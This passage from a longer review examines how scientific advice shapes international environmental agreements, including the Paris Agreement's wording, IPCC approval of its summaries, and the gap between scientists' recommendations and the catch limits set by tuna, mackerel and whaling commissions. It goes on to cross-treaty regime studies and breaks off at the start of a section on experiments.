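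Negotiators changed the wording considerably. Campaigners and some delegations wanted "net zero" or "decarbonisation". Farhana Yamin, a lawyer who advised the Marshall Islands, did much to promote a net-zero goal and fits Litfin's description of a knowledge broker. Oil producers objected to wording that singled out fossil fuels. The final phrase reuses terms from the 1992 climate convention, "emissions by sources and removals by sinks", which every government had already accepted.

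The 2009 papers were about carbon dioxide, but the new wording in Article 4 covers all greenhouse gases. If countries balance all of them using 100-year warming potentials, carbon dioxide emissions have to go below zero to make up for the remaining methane and nitrous oxide, and temperatures would slowly fall after a peak. Balancing carbon dioxide alone would roughly stop the warming. The treaty doesn't define "balance", so the goal depends partly on the warming potentials that governments took from the panel in 1997.

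Governments kept control of who does what. Each party writes its own climate plan, and the agreement has no formula for dividing the effort and no counterpart to Oslo's Annex II. One reason is that climate policy affects nearly every part of nearly every economy, while the Oslo negotiators dealt with one pollutant, about thirty countries and well-known equipment.

### What line-by-line approval does to the findings

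Supporters of the approval procedure say it leads governments to treat the results as their own, because a government that has accepted a sentence word by word cannot easily dispute it in a negotiation a few months later. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait opposed the statement that humans were affecting the climate. Delegates approved the phrase "discernible human influence", and the following summer most ministers at the climate talks endorsed the report and called for binding targets, which governments later agreed in Kyoto. In 2023, when the parties to the Paris Agreement first took stock of their progress, they copied figures from an approved summary into their decision, including a 43 percent cut in global emissions by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 °C.

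In 2016, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of the panel's summaries with the approved versions. They found that government review and approval usually made the summaries longer, by 17 to 53 percent in the assessment completed in 2014. Many changes added explanation or examples, but politically sensitive passages shrank when delegates could not agree on them.

The best-known exception occurred in Berlin in April 2014, when delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Some developing countries feared that others would use the groups against them in the talks leading to Paris. Delegates also cut most of a section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter it summarized, complained that the result should be called a summary "by" policymakers rather than "for" them. The deleted material remained in the underlying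 report, where few ministers would look for it. The governments had removed findings about how to divide the effort, a question they would reserve for themselves in Paris.

Governments do not always treat a report as their own after approving it, either. They approved the summary of the 1.5 °C report in October 2018, but two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" the report. In January 2026 the US government announced that it was leaving the panel.

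Approval failed completely in 2025 for UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook*, a separate assessment with a similar procedure. Governments met in Nairobi that October to approve its summary but could not agree, partly because of passages on fossil fuels and plastics. UNEP published the report in December with its findings intact, but without an approved summary or any government's endorsement. The report's co-chair, Robert Watson, who had been one of the ozone modellers at Würzburg and later chaired the IPCC, blamed a small number of countries.

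The IPCC's disputes in 2025 and 2026 have been about when to publish the three volumes of its seventh assessment. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported that governments meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a schedule. Some want all three volumes in 2028, in time for the second stocktake under the Paris Agreement. Others want to spread them over 2028 and 2029, and say that fitting science to a political calendar would politicise it.

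The timetable could affect how much of the new assessment is used under the Paris Agreement's main revision clause. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four remaining options, all of which would publish the first volume in April or May 2028 and the last between September 2028 and July 2029. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so even on the fastest schedule only the volume on physical science would be ready in time. The volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions, which bear more directly on what governments should do next, would come too late. When the session resumed online in December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

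## Fish and whales: comparing scientific advice with the limits commissions set

Fishing and whaling commissions ask their scientists which limits to adopt, often every year. The climate panel is not allowed to give governments that kind of advice. Researchers can therefore use the commissions' records to see how the gap between the limits scientists recommend and the limits commissions set changes with stocks, profits and political pressure.

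### From a stock estimate to a catch limit

Nobody can count the fish in an ocean, so scientists estimate their number by fitting a computer model to several kinds of incomplete data. *Mackerel Scomber scombrus*, a summary from Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute, lists the data used for north-east Atlantic mackerel: catch records, recaptured tagged fish, and three surveys, including one of eggs. The model gives less weight to catches before 2000 because scientists suspect that many went unreported.

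According to *On the importance of clarity in scientific advice for fisheries management* (Galland, Nickson and colleagues, 2018), the scientists then usually run one or more models, agree on a best estimate of the stock and its uncertainty, and pass this to the scientific committee, which turns it into advice. Besides the biology, the committee needs governments to say how quickly a depleted stock should recover and what risk of failure they accept.

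Many commissions aim for the maximum sustainable yield, the largest average catch that a stock can support indefinitely. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments around the north-east Atlantic, has a rule for this. Let *B* be the weight of spawning fish, *B*trigger a level below which the stock needs extra protection, and *F*MSY the fishing rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield. The recommended rate is:

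- *F*MSY, if *B* is at or above *B*trigger
- *F*MSY × *B* ÷ *B*trigger, if *B* is lower

Suppose *F*MSY means taking 20 percent of the stock a year and *B*trigger is 3 million tonnes. If the stock is only 2.4 million tonnes, the rate falls to 16 percent and the recommended catch is 384,000 tonnes instead of 480,000. If the stock is below a second, lower level, ICES reduces the recommended catch further so that the stock can recover to above that level, and recommends no fishing if a reduced catch would not allow this.

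Member states then decide on the limits. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits in a Schedule that forms part of the treaty, and changing it takes a three-fourths majority. A member that objects to a change in time is not bound by it. Andresen (1993), in *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission*, calls this a veto in practice. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) has a similar objection procedure and normally seeks consensus. Adjustments to the ozone treaty, by contrast, bind even the parties that voted against them.

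### Bluefin tuna

ICCAT manages two stocks of Atlantic bluefin tuna, a small western one and a larger eastern one that spawns in the Mediterranean. In 2008, ICCAT's scientists estimated that boats were fishing the eastern stock at at least three times the sustainable rate, and that its spawning stock was probably less than 20 percent of the level needed for the maximum sustainable yield (ICCAT 2008).

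Because the scientists did not trust the catches that countries had reported, they estimated the 2007 catch by multiplying the number of boats of each kind by a typical catch for that kind. Their estimate was about 61,100 tonnes, compared with a legal limit of 29,500 tonnes that year.

In November 2008 the members met in Marrakech. Scientists had recommended a catch of 8,500 to 15,000 tonnes, according to EUobserver's *Tuna campaigners blame EU for unsustainable quota*, but the members set the 2009 limit at 22,000 tonnes. That was 47 percent above the top of the range and more than two and a half times the bottom.

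| Fishing year | Scientific advice for the eastern stock, tonnes | ICCAT's limit, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | About 15,000 or less | 28,500 |
| 2009 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 22,000 |
| 2010 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 13,500 |
| 2020 | Up to 36,000, reached in steps | 36,000 |

At the same meeting the members cut the western limit from 2,100 tonnes to below 2,000. In that decision, ICCAT (2008) cited its scientists' finding that a constant limit below 2,100 tonnes would let the stock grow. The members therefore followed their scientific committee's advice for the western stock but exceeded it for the eastern one. The western cut had little effect on American boats, which had been catching much less than their share for several years. In a statement, *United States Pushes for Strong Measures to Protect Bluefin Tuna* (2008), the US government took credit for that cut and criticised the eastern limit,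 for which it had urged 15,000 tonnes. A strict eastern limit would not have reduced the catch of American boats, because they fished the western stock.

The members had planned in Marrakech to lower the eastern limit to 19,950 tonnes in 2010, EUbusiness reported. In November 2009 they set it at 13,500 tonnes instead, within the scientists' range. They did this without a new full assessment, and the 2008 assessment had reached nearly the same diagnosis as the one in 2006.

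ICCAT now faced a possible ban on international trade in Atlantic bluefin, which Monaco had proposed under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. The vote was due in March 2010. In a history of its measures that CITES circulated before the vote, ICCAT stressed that the new limit was consistent with scientific advice. The parties to CITES rejected the ban.

Some of the scientists involved came to a similar conclusion. In *The spectre of uncertainty in management of exploited fish stocks*, Fromentin, Bonhommeau and colleagues (2014) write that lobbies used gaps in the science to discredit the advice. In their view, the stock's later improvement shows management can succeed despite uncertainty when there is political will.

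As the stock grew, scientists advised higher catch limits. In 2017 ICCAT decided to raise the limit to 36,000 tonnes by 2020, and said it was following its scientific committee's advice. Saving Seafood reported that a campaigner from the conservation group WWF called the decision a scandal. This was an awkward position for conservation groups, which had relied on the scientists' figures in 2008.

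### Mackerel

Mackerel spend much of their time in national waters, so the coastal states negotiate the total catch themselves. In most recent years they agreed on a total that matched the advice but not on how to divide it. Each then set its own quota, and the quotas added up to more than the total. Catches exceeded the advice by an average of 39 percent over 15 years, according to MSC's *Mackerel supplies under threat*. (The MSC certifies sustainable fisheries.)

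| | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Advice for 2025 | 576,958 |
| Estimated catch in 2025 | 755,143 |
| Advice for 2026 | 174,357 |
| Limit for 2026 agreed by four coastal states | 299,010 |
| Advice for 2027 | Just under 352,000 |

ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) advised a low catch for 2026 because the stock had fallen below all of the safety levels in its rule. In December 2025 Norway, Britain, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a limit 71 percent above the advised catch. The UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* gives the four 79.45 percent of that limit and leaves the rest for others, such as the European Union.

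Scientists wanted a cut of 70 percent from the catch advised for 2025, and the four countries agreed to 48 percent. Measured from that year's actual catch, which was much larger than advised, the cuts are 77 and 60 percent. The gap is large on either measure, but trade press reports such as WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* made it look larger by comparing the 48 percent with the 77 percent.

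The Faroese government said the limit followed ICES's *F*MSY principle. That claim is defensible if the four countries applied the *F*MSY rate without the reductions ICES makes for a depleted stock. In that case, they accepted the scientists' model but rejected the cautious part of the rule.

The European Union at first followed the advice, setting a provisional quota in line with ICES for the first half of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities* (2025). In March its ministers abandoned that limit, and Ireland's quota fell by 48 percent instead of 70, according to RTÉ's *€32m mackerel agreement secured at EU council*. The four other countries had also made a 48 percent cut. If only one government follows the advice, it bears the whole loss of catch and leaves more fish for its neighbours.

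Governments can also penalise those who catch too much. In June 2026 the EU, Britain and Iceland closed their ports to Russian vessels carrying mackerel above an agreed limit, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026).

The advice for 2027 shows why a single year's gap can mislead. Jonassen (2026) reported in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* that it was twice the advice for 2026. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) described the same advice as an 11 percent cut. Both can be right if boats were on course to catch about 395,000 tonnes in 2026, more than twice what scientists had advised.

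Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, explains the jump in the advised catch in *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026). The stock had improved only slightly, but that put it just above the critical level, which raised the advised catch considerably. The four countries' limit of 299,010 tonnes was far above the 2026 advice but would have been 15 percent below the next year's. A longer record is more reliable than a single year's comparison. According to an industry group's count, reported in WeAreAquaculture's *North East Atlantic mackerel stock at lowest level in 20 years*, catches had exceeded the advice in every year but one since 1998.

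### Whaling before the moratorium

Whaling companies in the Antarctic made agreements among themselves in the 1930s, before most governments did (Gambell 1993, *International Management of Whales and Whaling*). The IWC, which began work in 1949, adopted the companies' way of counting whales, the "blue whale unit". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, because these yielded about the same amount of oil.

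The Antarctic limit was 16,000 units, so whalers could legally take 16,000 blue whales, 32,000 fin whales or 96,000 sei whales. The units were based on a whale's value to the industry, regardless of how rare it was. Crews had good reason to shoot even the last blue whales, since one kill brought in as much oil as two fin whales and counted the same against the limit. The 16,000 total was itself a guess by three scientists, one of whom later said that the others preferred it to 15,000 or 20,000 because it "looked more reliable".

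During the 1950s most members of the Scientific Committee thought the limit was too high, but they could not say by how much. In 1961 the commission appointed three independent scientists, later four, from countries without Antarctic whaling fleets. This group, known as the Committee of Three, gave the specific advice that the Scientific Committee had not.

The International Whaling Commission was slow to follow scientific advice. It set a limit of 10,000 blue whale units for the 1963–64 season. In 1964 the independent scientists recommended 4,000 units for the next season, falling to 2,000 two years later. The members could not agree on any limit, so the whaling countries settled on 8,000 among themselves and caught only about 7,000. The limit came down to 4,500 in 1965, but the commission did not set one below the estimated sustainable yield until 1967.

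Andresen thinks the precise advice helped, but that it mattered at least as much that fleets could no longer find enough whales to fill their quotas. The timing supports his view, since the largest cuts came after catches had already fallen short. By then, most Antarctic whaling countries had stopped making money from whaling and sold their quotas to Japan and the Soviet Union. But the scientists did have some influence. The Scientific Committee's chairman threatened to resign, and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) threatened to stop cooperating if whalers used its findings merely to deplete the stocks more efficiently.

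In the 1970s the commission dropped the blue whale unit, gave each stock its own limit and followed its scientists more often, though not always. In *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, Peterson (1992) treats the stricter procedures of 1974 and the moratorium of 1982 as the two major changes after the war. Whaling company managers, environmentalists and whale scientists (cetologists) influenced both decisions from outside government, and Peterson classes the scientists as an epistemic community. Andresen's history suggests that the scientists were most influential in the 1970s, after the industry declined and before environmentalists gained a majority in the commission.

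### The moratorium and the unused formula

In 1982 the IWC voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986, although its Scientific Committee had not recommended this. Existing rules protected the depleted stocks, and the FAO told the commission that there seemed to be no scientific justification for a worldwide ban. Scientists from countries without whaling fleets generally supported the ban because so little was known about the stocks, while those from the main whaling countries opposed it. The positions of the seismologists of 1959 had also matched their nationality.

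Andresen thinks the decision was mainly political. He is Norwegian and warns readers that this may bias him, since Norway strongly opposed the ban. Sidney Holt, who had served on the Committee of Three, thought a moratorium was scientifically useful because researchers could study the social relations of whales only if nobody was hunting them.

The commission had been open to any country from the start. For thirty years it had about fifteen members, and those opposed to whaling lacked the three-fourths majority they needed. Many more countries joined starting in the late 1970s, and most of them had no whalers to satisfy.

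Japan and Norway objected to the ban, so it did not legally bind them. But US law let the government punish countries that undermined a conservation agreement, by halving the fish they could catch in American waters or banning their fish products. In 1984 Japan promised to withdraw its objection. In return, the United States agreed not to apply these penalties for three years and tolerated a catch of 400 sperm whales in each of two seasons. Peterson also considers American pressure central to both of the commission's major changes.

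The Scientific Committee then developed a new formula, the Revised Management Procedure. It calculates a catch limit from past catches and estimates of current numbers, allows less when the estimates are uncertain, and sets the limit at zero for a badly depleted stock. The scientists tested it in simulations of whale populations over a hundred years, including cases where the data were wrong, and recommended it unanimously. At the 1993 meeting in Kyoto the commission declined to adopt it, and the committee's British chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned. He asked what the point of having a scientific committee was if the commission treated its unanimous recommendations with contempt.

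A year later the members provisionally accepted the formula, the day after creating a whale sanctuary around Antarctica (Animal People, *Whales for missiles*, 1994). They wanted to agree on inspection and other safeguards before using it, but never reached agreement. A shortage of whales does not explain why the formula went unused, at least for minke whales, which a University of Oregon case study estimates at 700,000 to 900,000 worldwide. Norway has used a version of the formula to set its own catches since it resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

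### How often commissions follow advice

Galland and colleagues went through the whole history of two tuna commissions and scored whether each decision matched the scientists' recommendation.

| | ICCAT, from 1970 | Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 39.0% | 17.0% |
| Acted, but not in line with the advice | 20.6% | 23.4% |
| Took no action | 40.4% | 59.6% |

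Inaction was the more common failure in both. When ICCAT did act, it followed the advice about two times in three.

The authors worked for the Pew Charitable Trusts, which campaigns for stricter fishing limits and paid for the study, and for a partner organisation. They counted a partial cut as a failure even if it was substantial, which lowers the scores. They also counted a decision as following the advice if the advice was vague enough to allow almost any limit, which raises them. The scores are also a poor measure of influence. A commission may follow advice that suited its members anyway, and one that agrees to half of a recommended cut may have accepted a much larger cut than it would have without its scientists.

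ICCAT seems to have improved. An independent panel told the commission in 2008 that the international community "deserves better performance" (ENN, *Collapsing fishery gets tuna commission a blast from own review*). A second panel, in 2016, found that management had improved, particularly for eastern bluefin, but raised a new concern about bigeye tuna (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Independent Review Calls for Improved Management of Atlantic Tunas and Sharks*, 2016). One scientist, Jean-Jacques Maguire, sat on both panels.

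In 2016, Griffin Carpenter and colleagues made a similar count of the catch limits that EU ministers set. Between 2001 and 2015, about seven in ten limits were above the scientific advice, and the average excess was 20 percent.

### Why limits depart from the advice

Short-term cost explains more of this record than anything else. ICCAT followed the advice where boats were not catching their full quota, and set limits above it where a cut would have hurt active fleets. The Independent blamed the 2008 decision on politicians with powerful fishing groups in their constituencies. Cost also helps explain why the whaling commission went further than its scientists advised, since most of the countries that voted for the moratorium had nothing to lose from it. The 2009 bluefin cut is consistent with this explanation. Cutting was as costly to the fleets as before, but the possibility of a trade ban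 had made not cutting costly too.

Vague advice is part of the problem. In 1998 scientists recommended a catch limit of 1,500 to 2,500 tonnes for western bluefin, and ICCAT chose 2,500. In 2014 they suggested raising the eastern limit "in steps over e.g. 2 or 3 years". A co-chair of the assessment meant each step to last that long, but ICCAT completed the whole increase in three years. In 2015 members treated 2028 as the scientists' target date for the recovery of bigeye tuna, when it was only the last year in the model's projections. Galland and colleagues note that such misreadings almost always lead to higher catches now or slower recovery. But the mackerel figure for 2026 and the upper end of the bluefin range for 2009 were unambiguous, so clearer writing would not have prevented those decisions.

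Scientific uncertainty alone cannot explain which way a commission decides. Fishing lobbies argued that estimates were too doubtful to justify a painful cut, while opponents of whaling used similar doubts to justify a complete ban. Uncertainty also gives governments a chance to influence the advice before they receive it. Scientists had two theories about how many young the western bluefin could produce. The more modest theory implied a lower target for the stock, which made its condition look much better. ICCAT's 2008 assessment group recorded that the commissioners had chosen to emphasise this theory in the advice after 2002. The group blamed the scientists for not explaining how uncertain the choice was. In such a case, the limit is close to the advice partly because governments influenced the advice.

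Treaty wording that requires commissions to use science does not ensure that they follow scientific advice. The whaling convention requires catch limits to rest on scientific findings, yet the commission set limits both above and below what its scientists advised. *Legal frameworks and the use of science in regional fisheries management organisations*, a thesis on the six largest commissions for fish other than tuna, found that all six treaties make science the key input but that the commissions differ in how consistently they follow it. A more specific clause in the whaling convention did a lot of harm by barring the commission from giving each country a quota or limiting the number of factory ships, so fleets raced one another for shares of the same total catch.

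Rights to opt out weaken catch limits even when no country uses them, because the other members may settle for whatever the least willing member will accept. Andresen finds this pattern through most of the whaling commission's first phase. But opt-outs cannot be the main cause of high limits in general. EU ministers also usually set catch limits above the scientific advice, even though they decide by majority and no member state can opt out.

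### Rules agreed in advance

Some commissions now try to avoid the annual argument. Governments and scientists agree beforehand on an objective, the data to use and a formula that turns the data into a catch limit. The scientists test the formula on many simulated stocks before the commission uses it to set limits, usually for several years at a time. Miller, Anganuzzi and colleagues reported in 2018 that only one of the five tuna commissions, the one for southern bluefin, was using a complete procedure of this kind. ICCAT adopted one for Atlantic bluefin in 2022.

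The early results are good, but the tests have been easy because members have little reason to resist a formula that gives them more fish. Southern bluefin members adopted their rule in 2011, and since then the limit has risen from about 9,400 tonnes to more than 20,000 while the stock has recovered. ICCAT's rule raised the eastern limit from 36,000 tonnes to 40,570 for 2023 to 2025.

Careful testing and unanimous support from scientists were not enough to get the whaling formula used, because by the time it was ready most members no longer wanted commercial whaling at any level. The coastal states have not agreed on a long-term strategy for mackerel, and a rule for setting the total catch would not settle how to divide it.

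A rule also moves the bargaining earlier, to when governments choose the objective and the level of risk. They may accept a cautious rule more easily then, because nobody knows yet whose quota it will reduce. But if the rule later calls for a deep cut, ICCAT's members still have to adopt the new limit, and each of them can still object.

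## Comparisons across many treaties

Researchers usually write case histories about treaties in which scientists were prominent. If experts matter mainly in those cases, a collection of case histories will exaggerate the influence of experts. Several groups of political scientists have therefore asked the same questions about many agreements and looked for patterns in the answers. They usually study "regimes", meaning a treaty and the later rules, committees and routines that develop around it. Much of what they measure therefore happens after negotiators have finished the text.

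### How researchers chose their cases

In a book published in 2000, Steinar Andresen, Tora Skodvin, Arild Underdal and Jørgen Wettestad compared the regimes for whaling, climate, ozone, North Sea pollution and European acid rain. They asked how far policy-makers followed scientific advice and whether the design of advisory bodies made a difference. The four chose these regimes because they best illustrated the complexity of global and regional cooperation, according to Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018) in *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*. Cases chosen for this reason may not be typical. Scientists advised all five regimes, so the book cannot compare regimes with and without scientific advice.

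Two larger projects converted case knowledge into numerical data. In the Oslo-Seattle project, Miles (2002) and five colleagues covered fourteen regimes, including the non-environmental regimes for satellite communications and nuclear non-proliferation. Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn used the International Regimes Database, which covers 23 environmental regimes, in a 2006 book. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young 2011) compared the two datasets.

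Both teams increased their number of cases by dividing regimes into parts and into periods before and after major changes. This gave the Oslo-Seattle team 44 cases, of which 37 were usable. The Regimes Database has 92 parts. Two experts separately scored each of 80 parts, and one expert scored each of the other 12, which makes 172 sets of scores. These provide less evidence than 172 separate cases would, because 80 of the parts were scored twice.

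The datasets also overlap. Ten of the fourteen Oslo-Seattle regimes deal with subjects that the Regimes Database also covers, such as ozone, whaling and oil pollution. Underdal, Andresen and Wettestad worked on both the 2000 book and the Oslo-Seattle project. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated studies would be.

Almost all the cases are agreements that states concluded. The failed protocol on biological weapons would not qualify, nor would a problem that scientists warned about but governments never discussed. Leaving such cases out can make science look either less or more powerful than it is. Suppose governments sign treaties on 20 of 40 problems that experts agree about, but on only 5 of another 40 that experts disagree about. Expert agreement has then raised the chance of a treaty from one in eight to one in two, but nobody could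 discover this from the 25 signed treaties alone. If the five had unusually strong political support, they might work as well as the twenty, and expert agreement would seem to make no difference. Leaving out talks that failed despite excellent science, however, exaggerates the power of science.

### How they scored science and success

The Oslo-Seattle team wrote case studies and then converted them into scores. For example, they rated each problem from 1 to 4 according to how "malign" it was, meaning how badly the parties' interests conflicted. They measured success both by how much behaviour changed compared with what would have happened without the regime, and by how close the regime came to the best collective result, the point at which no party could gain more without another losing.

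For the Regimes Database, outside experts answered more than 200 questions about each case. In most cases, one expert had a background in political science and another in law. In the 2011 comparison, Breitmeier and colleagues measured a regime's success by multiplying two scores. The first was for compliance or for improvement in the problem, and the second was for how much of that the regime had caused. The second score is a judgement about what would have happened without the regime, which no expert could observe.

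On science, both projects examined how well the parties understood the problem and whether the regime improved knowledge. The 2011 comparison has no variable for whether a definition, formula or number in the treaty came from experts. Governments can understand a problem well and still write the text without much help from scientists, and a treaty can fail even when experts wrote much of it.

Miles and his colleagues classed the Mediterranean Action Plan as ineffective, although Haas used it as evidence of scientific influence. What counts as success can also be controversial. Andresen and colleagues point out that the whaling regime scores high if the goal is what its anti-whaling majority wants, and low if the goal is an orderly whaling industry based on science.

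The coders also knew the outcome of each case, as Haas did when he rated the Mediterranean experts. Adding a second coder does not solve this problem, because the second coder knows the outcome too.

### What the figures show about knowledge

The table gives average partial correlations from the 2011 comparison. These run from −1 to 1 and show how closely two things vary together when a third is held constant. In each cell, the first figure is for behaviour (behavioural change or compliance) and the second is for the problem itself.

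| Factor | Oslo-Seattle | Regimes Database |
|---|---|---|
| Poor understanding of the problem | −0.36 and −0.31 | −0.30 and −0.20 |
| Regime improved knowledge | 0.59 and 0.27 | 0.28 and 0.22 |
| Majority voting instead of consensus | 0.01 and 0.08 | 0.17 and 0.10 |
| Power favours states that want action | 0.40 and 0.21 | −0.17 and −0.15 |
| Detailed and demanding rules | Not compared | 0.40 and 0.33 |

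The best-supported finding is that regimes do worse when the parties understand the problem poorly. It appears in both datasets and on both measures of success. The link is modest. Squaring these correlations suggests that understanding accounts for roughly 4 to 13 percent of the remaining differences between cases. In both datasets, poor understanding combined with strongly conflicting interests is especially harmful to solving the problem.

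The evidence that regimes do better when they improve knowledge is weaker. The simple correlations are positive in both datasets. But when Breitmeier and colleagues controlled for several other factors at once, the effect remained statistically significant only in the Oslo-Seattle data, where it was based on 26 or 27 cases. In the Regimes Database, the estimated effect on the problem itself was practically zero. Causation could also run the other way, because governments that already cooperate well are more likely to pay for research and share their data.

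Breitmeier and colleagues also looked for combinations of conditions that went with success or failure. Good understanding of the problem was part of every successful combination they found in the Regimes Database and all but one in the Oslo-Seattle data, though some combinations rest on very few cases. Many of the combinations that went with failure also included good understanding, so it seems to help a regime succeed but not to be enough by itself.

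Andresen and colleagues, who added biodiversity to the original five regimes, report that scientists hardly disagree about how serious the losses are, yet governments have not followed their advice.

The Oslo-Seattle team found that the odds of a significant improvement in behaviour were nineteen to one (a 95% chance) when a capable regime faced a well-understood problem with little conflict. The odds were one to eight (an 11% chance) when a weak regime faced a poorly understood problem with severe conflict. Because the two situations also differ in how capable the regime is and how severe the conflict is, these figures do not show how much of the gap comes from knowledge.

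Breitmeier and colleagues tested whether changes in understanding, conflict, voting rules, power and one further feature of a regime could predict changes in its results over time. These factors predicted most of the improvements but none of the declines. Changes in knowledge are unlikely to explain many declines, since scientists' understanding of a problem rarely gets worse.

### Where the results differ

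In simple comparisons, regimes in the Oslo-Seattle data did better when power favoured the states pushing for action, while those in the Regimes Database did slightly worse. Part of the reason is that the coders judged power differently. The Oslo-Seattle team thought the states pushing for action had the advantage in 42 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent in the Regimes Database. This gap remains among regimes that appear in both datasets. If specialists disagree about who was powerful in the same regime, their scores for scientific influence, which is hard to observe, are probably even less reliable.

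Breitmeier and colleagues suggest that power matters mainly when interests conflict. In the Regimes Database, the correlation between favourable power and compliance is 0.53 where interests are most incompatible and −0.14 where they largely agree. This explanation is sensible, but the role of power is still unclear because, as they note in a footnote, the pattern reverses if conflict is measured by states' incentives to break the rules.

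The finding about detailed and demanding rules comes only from the Regimes Database. Of the measures in either dataset, this one is the closest to the treaty text, and its link with success is among the strongest in the table. However, governments may write detailed rules mainly for problems they already expect to solve. Easier problems may also be easier to study, so good science, detailed and demanding rules, and success could appear together even if the science had little effect on the wording.

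### Whether the design of committees matters

Andresen and colleagues conclude that the design of a scientific committee matters but is "seldom decisive". Of the global regimes they studied, only the ozone regime made decisions that followed scientific advice. They attribute this partly to its expert panels, but also to cheap substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, American leadership and a fund for developing countries.

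They say that politically easy, or "benign", problems get better results, but also that the panels' consensus helped to make ozone count as benign. If agreement among experts helps make a problem easy, then that easiness cannot separately explain the experts' success.

Haas puts more weight on how panels are organised. He and Casey Stevens judged science panels by whether they produce "usable knowledge", meaning advice that is credible, legitimate and salient. In *International institutions and social learning in the management of global environmental risks*, Haas uses the acid rain convention as an example, because its monitoring programme and working groups choose research questions with some independence from politics.

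In *Preserving the Epistemic Authority of Science in World Politics*, Haas (2018) reports that more than 32 international science panels advise on the environment. He lists thirteen standards by which governments might judge them, including reputation, independence and openness about how members are chosen. He applies the list in detail only to the climate panel and acknowledges that there is little empirical research on the legitimacy of science, so the standards are more useful as hypotheses than as findings.

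Haas complains that the climate panel is still subordinate to governments' concerns. Andresen and colleagues think highly contested subjects require some political control at the final stage, and observe that governments give scientists more autonomy where there is less conflict. This makes Haas's claim hard to test, since independent panels may seem to work better only because governments allow them on easier subjects.

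Pia Kohler studied the less famous expert committees that advise treaties already in operation. For *Science Advice and Global Environmental Governance* (2019), she observed meetings, interviewed participants and analysed documents instead of assigning scores. She asked who the experts were, what knowledge the committees left out, and how the institutions worked. She also asks how much longer endosulfan, a pesticide that states added to the Stockholm Convention's list, would have stayed in use without the convention's expert committee. Another question is whether the desertification convention could have promoted its goal of "land degradation neutrality", which means balancing newly damaged land with restored land, without closer involvement of scientists. Her method is better than the datasets for tracing how advice reaches a list or a later decision, but it cannot show how typical her committees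 are.

She also found that committees describe themselves as insulated from politics even though political pressure is unavoidable. Experts from developed countries normally pay their own way, and Kohler warns that this could give private industry too many seats on the committees.

### Scientific clauses in treaty texts

The International Environmental Agreements Database (IEADB) offers a broader sample. Ronald Mitchell ran it at the University of Oregon until 2024, and Jean-Frédéric Morin now leads it at Université Laval, according to Earth System Governance's *ESG Data Directory* (2025). The database includes agreements whether or not they helped the environment, which reduces the bias towards famous successes, but it omits talks that produced no agreement.

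Researchers on the IEA Database Project coded the contents of 172 agreements (unrelated to the 172 sets of expert scores). They found that 146, or 85 percent, refer to science or research, but only 64, or 37 percent, have procedures for evaluating and revising their terms. IEADB's *Other codings of IEA design features* lists a separate dataset by Al-Abdulrazzak and colleagues (2017), which covers 266 agreements. Half of these require periodic expert review, and 13 percent have specific enforcement mechanisms.

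Half the agreements in one large sample require expert review, so such a clause is only weak evidence that scientists influenced a treaty's negotiators, who may have copied it from an earlier treaty. A clause that matches a specific recommendation, such as the Montreal Protocol's four-year review, is better evidence.

Recent quantitative research has mostly dealt with other questions. IEADB's list of publications for 2024 and 2025 includes work on amendment procedures, trade clauses, populist governments and which countries ratify together, but no title about scientific committees. The list may be incomplete because it relies partly on authors reporting their own work. For *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements* (2023), Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab built a very large ratification dataset and identified which countries were eligible to join each treaty,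 to avoid treating a country as unwilling when it was never allowed to join. Their main interest was lobbying and regional agreements.

The closest work on scientific bodies is Fournier's *Advisors to environmental treaty members*, which uses documents to compare more than 40 treaty committees on how diverse their members were and how much scientists and policy-makers interacted. Both features varied widely, and testing whether design matters requires such variation. Her doctoral research at Laval University and KU Leuven examines how the design of these committees affects the use of their knowledge. That requires a way to measure use, but the United Nations University memo *Reflecting on Science Uptake in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* describes the uptake of science in environmental policy as "poorly defined".

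## Experiments on scientific information and agreement

Comparisons across treaties cannot fully separate the effect of scientific knowledge from the political conditions that accompany it. Experimenters can separate the two by randomly assigning who gets which information. Economists have mostly studied students playing a game about a shared danger, and political scientists have mostly studied officials reading about research. One team questioned negotiators at the 2015 Paris climate conference. None of these experiments measured a change in a treaty's wording, so they test earlier steps in treaty-making.

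### A game with a shared loss

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether people still cooperate when they are unsure how bad a danger is or where it begins. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a second experiment, which put 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten.

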